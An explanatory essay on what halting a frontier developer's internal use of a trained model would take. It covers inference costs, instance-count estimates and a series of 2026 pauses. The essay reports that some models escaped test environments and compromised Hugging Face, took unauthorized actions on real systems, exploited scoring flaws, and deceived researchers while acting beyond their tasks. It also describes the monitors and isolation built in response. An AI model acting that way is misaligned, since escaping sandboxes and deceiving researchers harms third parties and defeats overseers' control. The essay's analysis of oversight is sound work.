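# Stopping a developer's internal use of a frontier AI model it has already trained

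## What does it mean for a developer to use its own model internally?

A developer uses its own AI model internally when it runs the model for its own work, whether or not it also sells access to customers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, use them to write software, run experiments, produce training data and check the behavior of other AI systems. Much of this work goes into building the next model. If a government or the company's own leadership wanted to end this use of a particular model, what would it take, and what would ending it achieve?

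Many papers call this practice internal deployment, but they define it differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drop the word "exclusively" because a model that is also sold to customers may do the same sensitive work inside the company. They include any model that performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure. The wider definition is safer for a halt, because under the narrow one a developer could take a model out of scope by selling access to it and still use every copy inside the company.

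### From training to daily work

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, illustrates how a model gets from training to everyday use. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input text to compute an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the model pieces of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the training material came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Further training then shaped the model into an assistant. Developers train models on clusters of thousands of accelerators,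 which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel.

Training produces several files of weights. Anthropic saved "snapshots" of Mythos Preview at various points during training and also had a "helpful only" version, which has no safeguards. Anyone with one of these files and enough accelerators can run the model.

Running a trained model is called inference. The accelerators load the weights and use them to compute outputs from inputs, without changing them. Inference costs far less than training. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and a few cents for answering a single query. Newer models have different costs, but the gap explains why a developer that has already paid for training will want to use the model widely.

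An instance is one running copy or session of a model, working on its own task. All instances of a model use the same weights. One set of loaded weights can serve many sessions at once, so the number of instances depends mainly on how many accelerators the company sets aside for them.

An agent is an instance with tools and a goal. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. An ordinary program executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs the next command. This loop can go on for hours without anyone typing, and one of the commands may start another agent.

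Before releasing Mythos Preview widely to its staff, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning how far its behavior matches what its developer intends. Anthropic had not done this for any earlier model, and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its infrastructure. It then made an early version available for internal use on February 24, 2026, while the model was still in development. By April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described a model in wide use across research, model training, security and the safeguards on customer products. The model was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days.

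### The main internal uses

Coding is the most familiar use. An engineer starts a session and describes a change, and the agent edits the code, runs the tests and proposes a result. The agent may also start other agents to help. Anthropic says its Claude models write more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026).

Developers also use their models to run experiments. A researcher sets a question, and an agent writes the script, launches the job on a cluster and reads the output. A person usually starts the first agent, and software starts much of what follows. The model can also monitor someone else's experiment. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's disclosure that its research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

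Data generation involves even less human work. A person writes a script once, and the script calls the model repeatedly to produce practice problems, worked solutions or sample conversations for training a later model. Evaluation often works the same way, though people also test models by hand. A testing program can give thousands of tasks to one model and have another grade the answers. Developers also run one model as part of training another, because training requires a score for each attempt at a task and a model can grade the attempts automatically. Anthropic used Claude models extensively as graders, monitors and scorers in training and evaluating Mythos Preview.

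A model can also review code changes from engineers or agents, checking for errors and security holes before the changes are merged. The review can start automatically when a change is submitted, or a person can request it. Anthropic lists this kind of AI-assisted review among its safeguards.

Developers also use models to monitor other models, and a program nearly always starts the monitoring. Anthropic runs an automated pipeline over its staff's sessions with Claude, and OpenAI has a similar system for its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how a model reviews the agents' sessions after they end, looks for conduct that departs from what the user wanted or from company rules, and sends suspicious cases to people.

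Telling staff to stop using the model would end the sessions they open themselves, if they obeyed, but scripts and pipelines that call the model on a schedule or in response to an event would keep running until somebody found them and switched them off.

### Use before release, and use without it

Developers normally use a model internally before they release it. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24 and announced it on April 7. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the period of internal use as at least six weeks. Even after the announcement, Anthropic did not release the model generally. It had found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so it offered access only to a limited set of partners for cyber defense. Anthropic's own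 staff continued to use the model.

The length of the internal period varies a good deal. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Delaney and colleagues report three weeks of safety testing before GPT-5's launch and take this as a sign that the gap has shortened. This is weak evidence, because the three weeks are how long METR, an outside evaluator, had access to the model. As Delaney and colleagues note, OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer.

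Developers keep some models entirely for internal use. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that disclosed two unreleased models, "Model 1" and "Model 2". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Model 2 as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June and has since followed with newer versions. Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been. Staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, and the company had no plans to release it.

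How far ahead Model 2 was depends on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it led by only 1.5 points on a general index of capability, which he equates with about a month of progress. He also notes that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. These results would fit a model built for internal work, which Mowshowitz offers as one possible reason for keeping it inside the company. Other possible reasons are that the model was too dangerous to release, or that releasing it would have helped competitors.

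Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). If so, such models are routine, and outsiders have heard of only a few. The disclosure also came late, since the report appeared a month after July 15, the last date it covered.

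Commercial incentives may make internal-only models more common. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to sell a model that speeds up AI research, because customers would include their rivals. Stix and colleagues point to Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a superintelligent system. They infer that the company will probably not release any of the models it builds before that system.

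### How internal use differs from customer use

A developer gives customers access to a model's weights only in combination with filters, usage limits and other controls, and it can configure the same model differently for different users. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, as two configurations of one model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the practical difference is that Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model that cannot complete them.

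Inside the company such controls can be lighter. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that developers often use helpful-only versions for research, where a refusal would get in the way. A reasonable argument for this is that the company knows who its employees are and controls the systems they work on, while a customer may be anonymous. But a safeguard can also be missing where the company meant to have one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

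Internal and customer-facing models differ even more in their access than in their safeguards. A customer's chatbot cannot change the developer's production systems, but Kwon and Casper write that an internal agent may read the company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. They add that employees may be able to rewrite the agent's standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems. Stix and colleagues made a similar argument in April 2025 but called it partly speculative, because no public evidence showed what permissions internal models had.

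Anthropic's April 2026 risk update confirms that Mythos Preview worked extensively as an autonomous agent, including in applications that use the company's computing resources, but had no permission to manage access controls. It also describes two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a cluster. An agent can only do that if it has real power over the machines the company uses for research. This evidence covers only one developer, and others may be stricter or looser.

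When a model is used only internally, fewer people can notice its faults. Customers complain about public models, researchers probe them, and journalists write about what goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that it often learns of strange behavior in released models from users' ratings, emails and social media posts. With an internal model, only the developer's staff, its monitoring systems and any outside evaluators it lets in can catch mistakes. Employees have some advantages as observers, because they know the model's common errors and, at Anthropic, usually review its work. But the public learns what they find only if the company reports it, by choice or because a disclosure law requires it.

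Developers can also change internal systems more freely. A company that sells a model has to keep each version fairly stable because customers build products on it. Kwon and Casper argue that this pressure does not apply to internal systems, so staff can keep retraining them, splitting off variants and linking them to one another without the natural checkpoint that a release provides. An order to stop using "Mythos Preview" or "Model 2" would therefore have to specify which snapshots and retrained variants it covers.

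## Why does halting training leave the model at work?

An order to stop training would not change any weights the developer has already saved. If the training run for the next model ended, all the work that uses the current one would continue, because inference needs only the saved weights. For this reason, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats training as a fixed cost, after which a developer can run any number of instances of the model.

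Yet much of the existing law is based on training. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the amount of training computation to identify the models that deserve most scrutiny. A regulator who started from those laws would naturally consider a training halt first.

### One long job against thousands of short ones

A large training run is a single scheduled job. Engineers reserve a cluster, start the run and monitor it for months. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many copies of an advanced model a developer could run, puts the training time at 35 days for GPT-3 and 95 for GPT-4. Because all the chips work on one program, a fairly small team can stop the run.

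Internal use consists of thousands of short jobs, which staff, scripts and agents start separately. Each job needs a few chips for a few minutes or hours. Ord points out that training works best with the chips together in one data centre, while a developer can spread inference over many sites, making inference harder to detect from outside.

Interruption also sets the developer back more in training than in internal use. The developer can resume a paused run from a snapshot, but a half-trained model is of little use, and the run loses value as it waits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a run started later would overtake them. By the same reasoning, after a six-month pause the developer might prefer to scrap the run and begin again.

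A trained model keeps all its abilities while stored on a disk, and loading it again is quick. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports times for Kimi K2, an openly downloadable model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and a file of about one terabyte. Loading the weights onto inference machines took several minutes from disk, 53 seconds by broadcasting them over the network and 7 seconds by sending each part directly to the machine that needed it. Kimi K2's developer, Moonshot AI, says on the page for its *Checkpoint Engine* software that loading the weights onto thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds. These times assume that the inference software is already running, so a cold start would take longer. Still, a developer could undo a halt on use in an afternoon, and the halt would last only as long as something prevented staff from loading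 the file.

### How many instances could the training chips run?

A rough calculation shows how much work a cluster can do once it stops training. The inputs are illustrative and do not describe any particular model.

Suppose a training run takes 5×10^26 operations, which is about what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. Suppose also that it lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The chips then perform

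5×10^26 ÷ 7.8×10^6 ≈ 6.4×10^19 operations a second.

A language model produces text in tokens, pieces of about three quarters of a word. The standard estimate is that each token costs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. GLM-5, a Chinese model, has 744 billion but uses 40 billion at a time. Those in use are the active parameters. With 2×10^11 of them, a token costs 4×10^11 operations, and the cluster could produce

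6.4×10^19 ÷ 4×10^11 ≈ 1.6×10^8 tokens a second.

At 50 tokens a second each, that is enough for 3.2 million instances.

This is probably too many, because inference tends to use chips less efficiently than training does. A chip producing text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that consists largely of inference. If inference were a quarter as efficient as the training run, the cluster could support 800,000 instances. These ranges are wide, so the real loss of efficiency could be smaller or larger, and long documents increase it.

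Published estimates use much the same method. *Counting AGIs* reconstructs an estimate for GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson took a training run of 3×10^25 operations over 115 days, or 3×10^18 a second, and divided by 10^12 operations per token to get 3 million tokens a second. That is enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. At 50 tokens a second, it would be enough for 60,000, about a fiftieth of the number in the example above, mainly because the GPT-4 cluster was some twenty times slower. Davidson expected the number of copies to keep growing. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the data, needs a hundred times the computation to train but only ten times as much per token to run, so its training cluster can run ten times as many copies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also written that the chips used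 to train a model could run "millions" of instances of it, based on cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that the chips OpenAI already uses for inference could produce about 19 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day, or 2.2×10^8 a second, which is close to the example. It equates this to the work of 7 million people, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is so wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day's work. On software tasks from the evaluator METR, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for what would take a person eight hours. An instance running around the clock at 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million a day, so by this measure it would do between half a day and five days of human work every day, though only on tasks the model can do at all.

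The training cluster is also only part of a large developer's stock of chips. An H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 35% of that speed, the run in the example would occupy about 190,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Many of the chips outside the training cluster were already running instances.

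### Where the freed chips go

After a training halt, a developer could use the freed chips to run more instances of the model it already has, because the same chips can train a model or run one. Developers already move chips between the two uses. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) reports that Moonshot kept its training and inference software on the same machines and alternated between them during reinforcement learning.

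Halting training frees chips that can run more instances of the model, and how many more depends on what the order counts as training. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If the 2024 share still held, moving the chips from final runs to inference would add only about a tenth to the number of instances OpenAI could run. A halt that covered all research computing could double the number.

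A halt on use would free chips for training, though the swap works less well in this direction, because inference can run on older chips at scattered sites that are poorly suited to a giant pretraining run. Those chips could still run smaller experiments, which may be what a developer most lacks. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a lack of chips for experiments is what holds AI research back, and that a developer should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of the best humans. On this view, a company forced to stop using its model would gain valuable chips for experiments.

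The argument is overstated because it leaves out routine work. Agents write code, launch jobs and find bugs, which saves researchers time even when the agents have no good ideas. The argument also depends on the developer being free to choose how it uses its chips. If a halt also covered experiments, the developer could only run more instances of the model, sell more inference to customers, leave the chips idle or give up the capacity.

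If a developer stops training, another company might take the computing power this frees. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and that SpaceX rents some of its own to Anthropic and Google. An order that bound only one developer could therefore free computing power for its competitors. To prevent this, a government would have to cover both training and internal use, or restrict what anyone may do with the freed chips. OpenAI has handled training and use separately. In August 2026, it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a separate pause in some inference on its research clusters.

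### Reinforcement learning is both at once

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop. The system draws a batch of tasks, and the current model makes several attempts at each, sometimes using tools. A checking program or another model scores the attempts. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and copies the new weights to the inference machines, which start on the next batch.

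Making the attempts is inference, which runs on the same software that serves customers, and it takes up much of the training time. Gholipour and colleagues measured it at 49% of each step, rising to 58% when the model reasoned at greater length, and they cite other studies that found about 70%, 85% and over 90%. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a 413-second step in training a small helper model. Attempts by a second model took about 300 seconds, judging them took 85, and updating the weights took about 10.

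If a training halt forbids only updates to the model, the developer could keep generating and scoring attempts, store them, and train on them when the halt ends. Gholipour and colleagues explain that attempts by an older version of a model are a poorer guide for updating a newer one, so the stored attempts would match the model exactly at the first update and less well with each later update. The developer could also pick out the best attempts and use them as fixed examples for a different model to imitate.

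Conversely, if a halt on use exempts whatever the developer calls training, the named model could keep working with tools inside its training environments, where some tasks could be real ones from the company's own codebase. The risks of use would remain. OpenAI has counted its frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk workloads because they can combine an advanced model with tools and network access.

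Some rules already count this kind of inference as training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) quotes a recital of the EU AI Act that includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" in a model's training computation. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a stricter method, which would trace every earlier computation that could have changed a model's output, including computation by other AI models, and stop only where a person had significantly changed the input. It would separately measure how fast a system computes while running.

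Both methods add up a total, whereas a halt order needs a rule that lets an operator classify a job while it is running. The simplest rule would put reinforcement learning under both kinds of halt, so halting either training or use would also stop the named model from generating attempts. But a halt on use would then block further safety training of the same model, unless the order made a narrow exception.

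### The same weights can become more capable

A training halt fixes the weights, but a model's performance also depends on how the developer runs it. Stix and colleagues define an AI system to include the prompts and databases connected to the model, because these strongly affect what it can do. During a halt, engineers could still write better instructions, build a search tool for the company's code or improve the program that divides a project among agents. The agents could do much of this work themselves.

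The developer can also let the model reason for longer before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining. The gains are largest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and they often level off after the developer increases inference by a few factors of ten.

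AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, shows how large the difference can be. Ord reports that the finished network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional player, when it chose moves without looking ahead. When the same network guided a search through thousands of possible continuations, it was rated 5,185. AlphaGo Lee, the earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, was rated 3,739. Go is an unusually favorable case because its rules always settle who won, while most research questions have no comparable way to settle whether an answer is right.

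Extra inference on each problem also leaves fewer instances for other problems. If the cluster in the example made 128 attempts at every problem, its 3.2 million instances could work on only 25,000 problems at a time, or 6,250 at the lower efficiency. Chips freed by a training halt and better search methods would each offset some of this. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, a small helper model proposes concepts to guide 128 attempts by a larger one, adding less than 0.3% to the computation. A strict training halt would prevent a developer from training a new helper, but the developer could still use one it already had.

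Safety tests run before a halt can go out of date even if the weights don't change. Ord argues that regulators should judge a model by what it can do with a large inference budget. He notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference into account.

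## What happened when models were stopped in 2026?

In 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work. None of these stops is known to have ended all internal use of a model. OpenAI came closest when it halted inference for its own research, but only for certain kinds of run.

| Stop | Who ordered it | What it covered | What kept running | How fast | How it ended |
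|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US Commerce Department | Use by foreign nationals; Anthropic cut off all customers | Anthropic's other models; use by American staff unknown | Same evening | Government lifted the controls on June 30 |
| OpenAI's research inference, summer | OpenAI | Runs in research clusters that could execute code or use internet tools | Runs without those abilities | Immediately, by OpenAI's account | One workload at a time |
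| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | OpenAI | Latest models intended for deployment | Smaller training runs | Not disclosed | After two weeks, but the largest run was still on hold on August 18 |
| Anthropic's tests and training, summer | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Other staff use | Not disclosed | Mostly over by August 31 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | A release planned for October | Reportedly, research on the same base model | Before launch | OpenAI dropped the release |
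| Anthropic's delays, November | Anthropic | Some releases, full internal use of one model, and the next pretraining run | Limited staff use of that model | Not disclosed | Pretraining delay of at least six weeks |

### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced earlier that month. An administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the government had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placing both models under export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. Anthropic would need a license to export or transfer the models and faced financial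 and civil penalties if it did not comply. The controls also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team had found one in Fable 5 and told the White House. A jailbreak mattered more than usual because, as The Hacker News (2026) describes, Anthropic had just found that its Mythos-class model could turn newly disclosed software flaws into working attacks in hours or even minutes, a task that used to take weeks.

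Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company cut off every customer that night. The order did not require it to cut off Americans, but Anthropic said it had to do so to ensure compliance. The likely reason is that it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

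A developer can withdraw a model from sale within hours, even one that Anthropic said had reached "hundreds of millions of people". This is easier than ending internal use, because customers reach a model through a few services that the developer or its cloud partners can switch off. Customers can also confirm that the model is gone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported customers' frustration four days after the suspension.

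What happened inside Anthropic is much less clear. The company said it was complying, so its foreign employees should have lost access. American employees could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic did not say whether they did. It wrote that it was disabling the models for "all our customers" and elsewhere that it was removing access for "all users", which may or may not include staff. GovConWire later described the restrictions as applying to "some company employees", which would fit a ban on only foreign employees.

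Early users of the models probably lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic announced no exception for them, and Bloomberg Government reported that the pause applied to all users. Neither mentioned early users specifically, so some of them may have kept access under a separate arrangement.

If American staff did carry on, the order reduced the number of people who could start an instance but not necessarily the number of instances, since one engineer can start many. The order might still have caused problems wherever people of different nationalities worked together. For example, an agent started by an American could write code that a foreign colleague reviewed, and it is unclear whether the government would have counted that as access to the model.

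Export controls are a poor way to halt internal use because they restrict who may receive a technology rather than what the company does with it. The government may have chosen export controls because they were available and binding. Axios notes that President Trump's executive order on testing models before release, issued earlier that month, was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing regime.

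The order also named only two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so staff and customers could still use Anthropic's other models instead. A government also cannot name a model it has not heard of. Anthropic may already have been using Model 2, which it disclosed only in August and which the order would not have covered.

Officials gave different conditions for lifting the controls. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, hoped that Anthropic would fix the safety problem and that the models would then return to general release, according to InfoQ. The official who spoke to Axios gave a condition outside Anthropic's control, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

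The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. GovConWire reports that Anthropic was by then working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would be based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover and to use. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could have used it in June to debate whether this jailbreak was serious enough, instead of disputing how to judge severity.

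### OpenAI's pauses in research and training

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). OpenAI says it immediately paused inference by frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This was a halt on internal use, since it stopped trained models that were working for OpenAI itself.

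OpenAI defined the pause by what a run could do rather than by model name. The rule covers any frontier model with the wrong kind of access, so nobody has to decide which snapshots and retrained variants count as "Mythos Preview" or "Model 2". It also targets the danger that had just appeared. A model that can only return text cannot break into another company's computers by itself, though a person could still act on what it wrote.

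Under the same definition, researchers could continue to use models that had neither code execution nor internet tools, for instance to grade answers or write practice problems. The pause also applied only to research clusters. OpenAI reported no pause in its staff's everyday use of coding agents, although those agents routinely execute code. One possible reason is that OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents. It acknowledged that, before the incident, it had not monitored all of its other runs that used tools.

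Restarting took much longer than stopping because OpenAI could stop all the runs with one rule but had to examine each workload before restarting it. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly". Some workloads then resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for runs that execute code written by a model. It also redesigned its networks so that one compromised workload could not by itself reach the internet or other internal systems.

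Meanwhile, on August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold until it had worked out further safeguards. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra workloads, and many had not resumed by August 18. Other Astra training and evaluations met the new security standard and went ahead. The policy's purpose was to gain time for safeguards, so it was reasonable to let work resume once they were in place, although OpenAI both wrote the standard and decided which workloads met it.

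OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. A government halting a model would also have to decide what to exempt, and would probably exempt safety and alignment work too. Some instances of the most worrying model would then always be running, and somebody would have to judge whether a given experiment was really about safety.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". The scope of this pause is unclear because OpenAI uses "deployment" for internal use as well as for release. The pause may have covered any model that staff would later use. If "deployment" here meant release to customers, OpenAI could have kept training a model meant only for its own researchers. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while it used smaller runs and tests to gather evidence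 that the model would behave well.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no figure for the delay. Monitoring now takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it checks, and staff must pause a suspicious run if they cannot clear it within 30 minutes. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Android Authority's report on the next model in the series, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The pauses therefore did not delay that launch for long.

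No government ordered any of these measures. According to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release. OpenAI published its account of the inference pause on August 18, several weeks after the pause began.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, but wrote in its own post that it paused the inference immediately after that incident. Both statements can be true if the incident prompted the first pause and Astra's abilities prompted much of what followed. Outsiders cannot check this because they have no independent record of when each pause began or how many runs it stopped.

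### Anthropic's pauses in testing and training

On July 30, Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests. In all of these cases, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what the models could do.

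Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two pauses that followed. In the first, the company stopped outside organizations from running cyber evaluations on unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It used the time to build an automatic detector that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved the riskiest tests to more strongly isolated environments. Both internal and external evaluations were running again by August 31.

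The second pause lasted several weeks and covered reinforcement learning on unreleased models, but only in the higher-risk environments. An environment is a set of tasks, the tools the model may use, and the program that scores its attempts. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but it was keeping some environments offline until staff could review them by hand and others until an improved version of the detector was ready. The company said in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that it had wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test systems.

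Both pauses applied to particular tasks and left most internal use unaffected. Anthropic extended its monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", so agents were still working across the company. At the end of August, it was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Those controls would help in a halt because they would let the company automatically refuse certain internal requests.

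The companies relied on models for the repairs. Anthropic had unreleased models try to escape from its test systems so that engineers could find and fix the weaknesses. OpenAI was also investing in using its models to test its security boundaries. Completely halting the newest model would have removed one of the tools the companies were using to make it safe to restart. Older models could do some of this work, but they might miss a flaw that a stronger model would find.

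In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because staff were creating new ones faster than the company could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat, and required staff to fix them before using them again. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the July incidents. Reviewers deciding what may restart could make the same mistake in any stop that ends one workload at a time, including OpenAI's.

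The pauses also became public late. On August 19, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training environments. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI's pause was broader and covered all reinforcement learning on its latest models. But a reader in mid-August would have concluded that Anthropic had paused nothing, when it had probably already paused those environments.

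### Stopping a release without stopping use

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. According to Gangwar's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests.

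These faults would matter at least as much inside the company, where agents have more access than a customer's chatbot does. But OpenAI's decision was about release, as CBS News also reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It is not publicly known whether staff had been using GPT-6.1 Astra for their own work, or whether they stopped.

The best hint comes secondhand from *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short note on the Wall Street Journal's report. It says that OpenAI would use the same base model, the product of pretraining, for further research. If Davis is right, OpenAI gave up one finished version but kept the base model, which was the most expensive part. Researchers could then run the base model in experiments or train a better-behaved assistant from it.

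Anthropic's Model 2 shows more clearly how little can change inside a company when it decides not to release a model, because staff were using it heavily. Axios reported in August that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Yet in the risk report that disclosed the model, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

In Anthropic's November 30 announcement, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. He wrote that it had also "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model", limiting the model's use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes both passages. OpenAI had likewise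 delayed Astra's release and paused some of its internal work on the model.

It is hard to tell how strict that limit was, because in the passage Amodei does not name the model or say how many people could use it, what tasks they could give it or how long the delay was. He wrote in the past tense, so the limit may already have ended. It may also have been easier to impose than a halt on an established model. If Anthropic limited the model before staff had built scripts and pipelines around it, there was much less to find and switch off.

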